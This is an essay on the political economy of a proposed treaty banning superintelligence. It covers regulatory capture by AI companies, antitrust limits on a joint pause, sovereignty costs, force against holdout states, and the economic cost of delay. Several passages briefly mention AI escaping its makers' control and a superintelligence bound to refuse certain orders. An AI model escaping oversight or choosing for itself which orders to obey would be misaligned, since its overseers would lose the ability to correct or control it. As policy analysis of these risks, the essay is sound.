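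A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose a safety rule adds 2 to the leader's cost per unit and 10 to its only rival's. In the Cournot example, the leader takes customers from the rival, and its earnings, before subtracting the race cost, rise from 711 to 822. The rival's earnings fall to 427, which no longer covers its race cost of 500, so it leaves. With these two firms, the leader gains whenever the rule raises the rival's cost per unit by more than twice as much as its own.

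In the MIRI draft, this could happen through the list of approved training methods and the duty to keep chips in monitored facilities. A developer whose method is already on the list can start work while a competitor waits for approval. A large cloud company that runs a monitored site might also offer space to its own AI division before offering any to a start-up.

Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules are easiest to pass when somebody respectable wants them too. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from it because their legal competitors had to close. In an AI treaty, the temptation to form such an alliance would be strongest over exemptions. Patients' groups would have good reasons to ask for many medical exemptions from the cap, and the companies that trained the exempted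 models would get experience and hardware that nobody else could get.

Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. Rich countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. American growers argued that they had no adequate substitute, and for 2005 the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991.

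### Which rules the companies want

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI systems may soon be able to design their own successors. The company thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expected to slow or pause its own if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Its chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreeing on common limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

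None of them was endorsing a ban. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026).

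Most of Amodei's proposals resemble a licence. A company with thousands of staff and a Washington office can pass audits, and the cost may keep others out. A ban would stop the project that these companies have raised money and signed computing contracts to pursue. All three theories therefore predict that incumbents will prefer licences to bans, and so far they have. Yandle's theory also suggests how campaigners and companies might come to support the same demand. A company could back the Future of Life Institute's call for a safety guarantee while lobbying for a definition that is easy to meet.

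Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do is weaker evidence of its motives than it looks, because a company would make the same offer whether it sincerely feared disaster or cared only about profit. A joint pause would let every leading developer save the cost of the race while keeping its customers. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. However, Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing contracts during a pause, which would reduce its savings.

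Costly actions that a company takes alone are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI delayed its stock market listing, and Altman gave its safety work as the reason. Neither step is strong evidence, because evaluators cost a large company little and a company can have several reasons to delay a listing.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This test is unfair in one respect, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and companies that slow down by agreement may break the law.

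The money spent on lobbying has grown quickly:

- In 2025 Anthropic spent $3.13 million on direct federal lobbying and OpenAI $2.99 million, according to *OPEC for Tokens?*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Divergent Compute.
- In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's spending nearly tripled from a year earlier to $3.53 million, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.
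- In the third quarter OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

These sums are tiny next to what a treaty would put at stake. Anthropic's spending for the half-year was less than half an hour's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the companies could easily spend far more if a treaty became likely. The figures also do not show what positions the companies are pushing for. *OPEC for Tokens?* lists government procurement, cybersecurity and cloud infrastructure among the subjects that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, but not a treaty.

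Other political money has gone towards fewer rules. OpenAI and the investment firm a16z back political committees that spent heavily in the 2026 midterm elections to block state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. This fits a simpler theory, that companies resist most regulation and then try to shape what they cannot stop.

The charge that a treaty serves incumbents is therefore much stronger against a licensing treaty than against a ban. A cap would protect the owners of existing large models from competition, but no frontier developer has asked for one, and the MIRI draft comes from people who want the industry to stop. Developers could start asking for a cap if governments seemed determined to act. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed controls on them for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when regulation looked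 likely and it was developing substitutes. An AI company that expected a cap would have strong reason to help write it and to ask for one just below its own best model.

### When slowing down together breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually treated this way.

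A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that a court could therefore condemn it per se. He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers pause similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

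| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Others can carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's product | Depends on the auditor's access and judgment |
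| Companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output | Still needs verification and penalties |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement exists.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still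 have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

Four consumers filed the first such lawsuit six days after Amodei's September essay. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that by discussing a waiver, the companies showed they knew the antitrust risk. They do not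 allege that the safety concerns are fake.

Plaintiffs will probably find it hard to show from these statements alone that the companies agreed on anything definite, since companies can agree that AI should slow down without agreeing on how much. A verified pause of the kind Anthropic described would give plaintiffs a much easier case.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted their sincerity in asking for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators were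 more receptive and at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. In an earlier Lawfare article, he suggested safe harbours for safety work, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for companies sharing information about cyberattacks.

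The antitrust problem would largely disappear, Felstead explains, if a statute required developers to stop at a given capability threshold, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. By the same reasoning, a treaty would protect companies once their governments had written its limits into national law, but only for what that law required. If a treaty merely encouraged developers to agree on a slower pace, or left an industry association to set the limits, the companies could again be in the same legal position as the engineers.

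Competition law does little to stop companies from lobbying for a restraint that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small American mining company accused the miners' union and large coal companies of conspiring to drive small mines out of business. They had allegedly agreed on wages that small mines could not afford, and persuaded the government to require high wages from companies that sold coal to a federal power agency. The Supreme Court held that the wage agreement could break the law but that lobbying the government did not, even if its purpose was to eliminate competitors. AI companies could likewise jointly ask for a low cap. A treaty would therefore reduce the danger of an illegal cartel but make it more important to prevent capture.

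### The comparison with OPEC

Some critics see restrictions on AI as a legal cartel. *OPEC for Tokens?* compares the American reviews of new models in 2026 with the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, whose members limit oil production to support its price. It cites the voluntary reviews, the suspension of two Anthropic models, and OpenAI's agreement to launch its newest model only to approved customers at first. It argues that delaying better and cheaper models helps companies charge more for the ones they already have. The price of a given level of AI ability had fallen about fiftyfold a year for three years, but fell by only about 6% in the first part of 2026.

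The timing does not fit very well, because the executive order that created the reviews came in June, but the 6% covers the months since January. *OPEC for Tokens?* itself mentions other possible causes, such as hardware costs and a changing mix of demand.

The article is about national reviews, and the comparison with OPEC fits a treaty even less well. OPEC limits how much oil its members sell, but a training cap lets companies answer as many questions as their chips can handle. OPEC's members are sellers who want a high price, while most members of an AI treaty would be buyers. Anyone can also download an open-weight model for free, but oil importers have no free substitute for oil.

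The MIRI draft's limit on world chip output resembles an OPEC quota. The companies that would profit from scarce chips are in the United States, so other members have good reason to demand a say in that limit.

### Capture through local governments and state-linked firms

Stigler was writing about private companies and a government separate from them. In China the two are harder to tell apart, so capture would work differently. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, relies on national regulators that are independent of politics. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and usually enforce AI rules in campaigns, when the leadership wants results. Such a regulator might overlook a training run because a senior official wanted the model, even if no company had lobbied for it.

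China's local governments could also weaken enforcement, because they do much of it day to day. Their leaders win promotion partly through economic growth and investment, and some want to protect a favoured AI company. Anhui province, for example, supports the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its economic strategy around data centres. An official in either province might delay an inspection or help a company present a large training run as several small ones.

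This is roughly what happened with air pollution. When the central government set clean-air targets in 2013, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, switching off monitors and delaying enforcement. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local governments.

Regulators like those in China's civil nuclear industry may be a more realistic aim than independent ones. They belong to Party-led ministries, but they are technically competent and work alongside IAEA inspectors. A treaty could require similar regulators for data centres, and central inspectors wherever a local government has a stake in one. That would not help if the central government wanted to cheat. Local conflicts of interest also arise outside China, since any town that depends on a data centre for its taxes has a reason to be lenient.

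### Safeguards and how they have worked

Amodei based his embedded evaluators on the supervisors who work inside large American banks. Their record is discouraging. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks and depended on them for information. People who work inside a company for years tend to adopt its view of what is reasonable. A treaty body could rotate its inspectors between companies and forbid them to work for an AI company for some years after they leave, although this would make it harder to hire good inspectors.

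Joint approval by American and Chinese inspectors, as in the MIRI draft, is a stronger protection. A Chinese inspector has little reason to favour OpenAI but may have reason to obstruct it, so companies would need a way to appeal. The two governments could also agree to be lenient with each other's national champions at everyone else's expense. Including inspectors from a country with no frontier developer would make that harder.

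Publishing decisions and making exemptions expire can help. Governments that wanted to keep using methyl bromide had to request a temporary exemption for each crop, and a technical committee reviewed each request in public. The American exemptions shrank over the following decade and ended after 2016. Publishing everything could be dangerous in AI, because cheats could learn what to try from a list of forbidden training methods. The technical body could still publish each exempted company's name, the size of its training run and the reason for the exemption, and share the rest with governments in confidence.

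An engineer who leaves a frontier developer to advise the technical body may own shares whose value depends on the next decision about the cap. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels include industry experts, who have to disclose their interests. These experts gave governments practical knowledge about substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals that would have been hard to find elsewhere. Disclosure alone is probably too weak a protection against conflicts of interest in AI, where a single decision could change a company's value by many billions of dollars. The treaty could reasonably require experts to sell their shares before they vote, and let those still employed by a company give evidence without a vote.

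A tax can reduce the reward for capture. When the United States began to limit CFC production, it gave existing producers free allowances based on their 1986 output. The shortage raised prices and producers stood to gain, so Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to recover the windfall. In the Cournot example, a 90% tax on each owner's profit would cut the value of a tight cap from 417 a year to about 42, leaving the owner much less reason to lobby for it. But the government would collect the other 375, and might become reluctant to loosen the cap even when it was safe. Members could reduce that incentive by paying the money into a common fund that no single government controls.

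## What states give up in sovereignty, and what they keep

Under the MIRI draft, a French university could not train a medium-sized model without the consent of an American and a Chinese official. Many governments would call this a loss of sovereignty. Supporters of a ban answer that they would lose far more sovereignty to superintelligence. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that superintelligence "would strip all states of their sovereignty".

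Both can be right, because the word covers several things. The political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four of them in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999):

- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent country that can sign treaties.
- Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace of 1648, means that no outside authority takes part in governing the country.
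- Domestic sovereignty is the government's actual ability to control what happens within its borders.
- Interdependence sovereignty is its ability to control what crosses those borders, such as goods, people and data.

A country can have one without another. Taiwan's government controls its territory, but few states recognise it.

Krasner's list leaves out a common worry, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time without answering to anyone. He applies the idea to states too. A small country may have full recognition and no foreign inspectors but still shape its policy around what a powerful neighbour might do to it.

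Signing a treaty is a use of legal sovereignty. In the S.S. *Wimbledon* case (1923), an international court held Germany to its promise at Versailles to keep the Kiel Canal open, and wrote that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that joins a treaty on superintelligence would mostly give up Westphalian sovereignty, and the argument for joining is that the state would be less exposed to domination.

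### What members would have to accept

| Clause in the MIRI draft | Sovereignty affected | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Westphalian | IAEA inspectors, cameras and seals in nuclear plants |
| A register of large chip clusters, and approval before chips move | Westphalian and interdependence | The exchange of weapons' locations under the START I treaty of 1991 |
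| Interviews with researchers, and auditors in some organisations | Westphalian | The IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol, under which inspectors may interview plant operators |
| No sales of chips or chipmaking machines to holdouts | Interdependence | CoCom, the Western controls on exports to the Communist bloc |
| A council that starts with the United States and China | Westphalian, with a risk of domination | The permanent members of the UN Security Council |
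| Disputes that go to the council | Westphalian | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Withdrawal only after giving up large chip clusters | Legal | The withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no such condition |
| Force as a last resort | All four | Security Council action under the UN Charter |

The inspections have the best precedents. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other watch the gates of missile factories for years. But unlike a reactor, a data centre may also hold a ministry's files or a hospital's records. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow lighter methods at sensitive sites, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit that members might see this as unfair. The countries with the most military data centres, likely the two founders, would benefit most.

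Members would also have to accept surprise visits, which the draft calls challenge inspections. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Until the inspectors got in, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

The clauses about people intrude further. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and could keep track of where they work. The researcher's own government could send an observer to the interview. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, so most countries would have very few people to interview, though Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, would have many.

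Every member would also have to protect whistleblowers, including its own public officials, who told the coalition about hidden chips or secret training. Normally a state decides which disclosures by its officials are crimes. Under this treaty, a government could not punish an official for revealing a secret military project to a body run by two foreign powers, as long as the report was credible and made in good faith. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from their own governments.

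Under the MIRI draft, members also promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", an arms-control term for monitoring from a distance. Cold War treaties contained the same promise, which mainly protected satellites and radar stations outside the other side's territory. The draft's definition also includes cyber and signals capabilities, so a member might have to tolerate American hackers in its networks if they were looking for undeclared chips. The draft requires such monitoring to follow international law, but governments disagree about what that law allows in cyberspace.

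Some governments would gain domestic sovereignty from the treaty. Few governments know how many AI chips are in their country or what those chips are running. A member would have a register of every large cluster, with serial numbers, and outside experts to help it police companies richer than many states. The register would also help a government that wanted to watch its own citizens.

### Two founders and everyone else

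The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council, though they could admit others. The council would need consensus for any active decision, which would protect each founder from the other but have odd results for everyone else.

A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either founder, the United States or China, could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it. A finding that a member broke the treaty also seems to need consensus, so each founder would have to agree to any finding against itself. Even the UN Security Council requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully.

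The amendment clause gives the founders even more power. Under the MIRI draft, a change to the treaty takes effect for every member once the council agrees to it, and other members can only make recommendations. Two governments could therefore rewrite the obligations of more than a hundred. They could raise the cap for a joint project of their own while everyone else's chips stayed under inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol lets two-thirds of its members tighten controls on listed chemicals without the consent of the rest.

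The obvious comparison is with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections that are not required of the five. In return, the treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members promise to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament.

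Other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained for decades that the five members allowed nuclear weapons have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. India refused to sign the treaty, calling it discriminatory, and tested nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both negotiate on nuclear disarmament and conclude the negotiations. The treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Powerful members also made an exception for a friendly state. In 2008 the group of countries that export nuclear technology agreed, at American urging, to trade with India although it had never signed the treaty.

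But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted. It has 191 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most states seem to have decided that having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours was worth the unequal treatment. A superintelligence treaty might last for the same reason, if its members were convinced of the danger.

The MIRI draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty about what states may have, but less fair about who makes the decisions. The ban also applies to the founders, the United States and China, and inspectors would work in their data centres. But American and Chinese companies would still own most of the best existing large models, so the two countries would be privileged in practice. The technical body must pass everything it learns to their governments but has no such duty to other members, who would have to trust what each founder says about the other. Rivalry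 between the two would help expose one founder cheating alone, but not if both agreed to bend the rules.

Taiwan would be in the most awkward position, since China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA inspectors verify Taiwan's compliance with that treaty under an arrangement that includes the United States. But under the MIRI draft, China would hold a veto in the body that monitors TSMC's factories, whereas it does not control the IAEA.

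Scher and colleagues leave the council's membership to negotiation and expect that other states with power over AI development may join. A government with something to offer could ask for a seat, for founders to abstain in cases about their own conduct, and for any loosening of the cap to need the support of most members. Requiring that support would do little harm to the treaty's purpose, because it would slow only changes that make AI development more dangerous.

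### Force against a state that never signed

The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to air strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, these are a last resort after diplomacy and sanctions. They may target states that never joined. The member must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not occupy territory or overthrow a government.

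The UN Charter bans force between states, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise it, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting early.

Most international lawyers would probably reject this. Many accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, a standard that goes back to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A laboratory halfway through a training run is not attacking anyone, and its owners may believe the result will be harmless. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981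 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon later, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Scher and colleagues cite other cases, including the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states use force against weapons programmes, but not whether the law allows it. A supporter of the draft could reply that the law dates from a time when no laboratory could kill everyone by accident, and that waiting for an armed attack makes no sense if nobody would survive it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, perhaps through the treaty.

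But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The MIRI draft's members promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, but Brazil would not be bound by that promise if it had stayed out. Nor could members secure Brazil's consent through an unlawful threat of force, because the convention makes a treaty signed under such a threat void. Economic pressure does not normally void a treaty, so sanctions would be legally safer.

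The threshold for force could also be low. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the cap as an attempt at superintelligence, so even a run at twice the cap would formally qualify. The holdout's protection would be the rule that force must be necessary and proportionate, but the council would apply that rule only after the attack. If the attacker was the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself.

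The Security Council offers a better legal route. It can declare something a threat to peace and issue orders that bind every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The United States and China would have two of the nine votes they needed, but they would also have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto the resolution. A resolution could make force lawful, but an air strike on a nuclear-armed holdout would be just as dangerous with one as without.

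Force against a member raises a different problem, because the member would have agreed to it in advance. Cyprus gave similar consent in 1960, when it accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still in the north of the island. The MIRI draft forbids occupation, which the Cypriot treaty did not explicitly do. But that treaty allowed action only to restore the order it had set up, and this limit did little to prevent an occupation.

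### The shutdown of June 2026

States can also lose control over AI without a treaty. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic saw no other way to comply, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening but left its other models running.

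The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports (Kahn, 2026). It feared that people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique for doing so had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later the department let the company release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

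*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the MP Al Carns, who said that a decision in Washington, which British voters could not influence, took a tool away from British hospitals, companies and researchers. No foreign official entered a British data centre, and nobody questioned Britain's legal independence. The practical harm was probably small, since the cut-off was short and other models still worked. But this hardly matters by Pettit's standard, under which a state is dominated if another can cut it off at will, even if the other rarely does so.

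Europe would find it hard to escape this dependence. Nolan reports that the EU relies on outsiders for more than 80% of its technology, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls for European frontier models and objects that talk of existential risk serves to justify restricting access to the best systems.

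The MIRI draft would stop much of this. Europe could build the data centres if it admitted inspectors, but it could not train a rival to Fable 5. No article requires American companies to keep serving the other members. The United States could issue the same order under the treaty, and Europe would have lost the right to build a replacement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a middle power would have good reason to demand something similar, such as guaranteed access to existing models for as long as the cap lasts.

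The draft's possible verification methods include a new off switch: chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. The June order affected models on American companies' systems, whereas this switch could reach chips that a member had bought and installed at home. Using it would require the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, so neither could use it alone in a trade dispute. Whether that is safer for a country than the present situation depends on how often it expects to be in dispute with both governments at once.

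Open-weight models provide some protection with or without a treaty, because nobody can take back a file that a government has already downloaded. Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and American export controls cannot restrict them.

### Betting on a superpower

Most states would arguably lose more without a treaty than with one. In a race, they would probably back one superpower and hope for the best, a bet that Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The bet succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and the race does not end in a great-power war. Even then, the ally could not resist if the superpower later ignored its borders or laws.

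Some invented odds show how these conditions combine. Suppose the patron has a 50% chance of winning, an 85% chance of keeping control and an 80% chance of avoiding war. Multiplying these gives a 34% chance of a safe victory. If there is then a 50% chance that the patron respects its allies, the ally has a 17% chance of remaining independent.

Suppose the ally joins a treaty instead. If the treaty collapses, the ally returns to the race with an offended patron and only a 5% chance of staying independent. Even if living under an American-Chinese council is worth only half as much as full independence, joining is better when the treaty has more than about a 27% chance of holding. For someone who is 90% sure that the patron would respect its allies, the treaty would need a 57% chance of holding.

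The disagreement is therefore largely about how the United States would behave once it no longer needed other countries. Britain, Japan and West Germany depended on American protection throughout the Cold War and kept their elections, their laws and most of their policies. But the United States also needed them against the Soviet Union. Nolan notes that European governments have more recently faced unexpected American tariffs and an American demand that Denmark surrender Greenland.

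The wager also depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon and giving its owner a decisive advantage. If AI stops improving well short of that, an ally of the United States would keep roughly its current independence even without a treaty. A treaty member would have admitted foreign inspectors and accepted a foreign veto to prevent something that was not going to happen.

### Keeping leverage without a ban

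Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes another way for middle powers to avoid becoming vassals. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, but argues that the United States still needs help to beat China. Forethought therefore suggests that US allies should offer their support in return for guaranteed access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American firms, and comparable access for their armed forces.

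The hope is that access to AI would be enough to keep middle powers rich. AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, workers' know-how and established suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain should go to whoever owns the factories. To secure access, middle powers could buy large stakes in the AI companies or host data centres for them. They would also need a threat, such as Forethought's suggestion of selling chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if the US government broke the agreement.

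This may fail if the United States pulls too far ahead, so the plan has a second stage. Middle powers would use their remaining leverage to insist that any superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, no matter who gave the order. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. Forethought acknowledges that the promise would bind only if Americans could never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Checking the promise would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine.

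The treaty is easier to verify than Forethought's plan, since inspectors would count chips and arithmetic operations. It also deals with loss of control, which the plan leaves mostly to the Americans. An agreement between the United States and Japan would not constrain a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control. The plan includes a demand for a pause, but Forethought expects that the United States may refuse if it thinks the risk of misalignment is low.

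Forethought's plan can start now and in parts, which is an advantage. A government that negotiates access to Fable 5 for its hospitals benefits even if the rest of the plan never happens. The plan doesn't need Chinese cooperation, and it keeps power spread among more countries, which Forethought thinks would leave the world less exposed if American democracy failed. In the same essay, Forethought admits that more independent powers could mean more wars and more racing.

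The two approaches conflict over China. In Forethought's plan, a middle power has leverage because each superpower fears that the middle power will help the other. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would reduce that fear, giving them less reason to compete for the loyalty of the Netherlands or South Korea. Nolan reports that Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, told Fortune he did not want a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world". A council with two members could come close to that. Middle powers that want a seat on it, or guaranteed access to existing models, should therefore ask before the superpowers settle their terms, while both still need the chip supply chain and each still worries about the other.

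## Who gains and who loses from delay

Guaranteed access to existing models would give a country the benefits of today's AI, but not those that better AI might have brought later. A treaty would mean somewhat less economic growth, medical progress and profit, but it could prevent a catastrophe and postpone both sudden mass unemployment and the subordination of most countries to the winner of a race to superintelligence. Everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe, because it could kill anyone, but a cancer patient or an AI investor loses far more from the delay than a healthy schoolteacher does.

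### How much growth is at stake

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer changed that rate for long. The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks AI might change it, but not soon, because of weak links, the slow steps that hold back everything around them (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

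In one illustration described in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Spread over 20 years, that adds less than one percentage point to yearly growth. By contrast, Jones's fastest modelled scenario reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% because it forecasts earlier automation.

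A treaty's economic cost would probably start small and grow. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti calculated that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept getting better machines for the old ones. Under the MIRI draft, businesses could still find new tasks for existing models, and most have barely begun to do so. Once they had automated everything those models can do, people would keep doing the remaining tasks for as long as the cap lasted.

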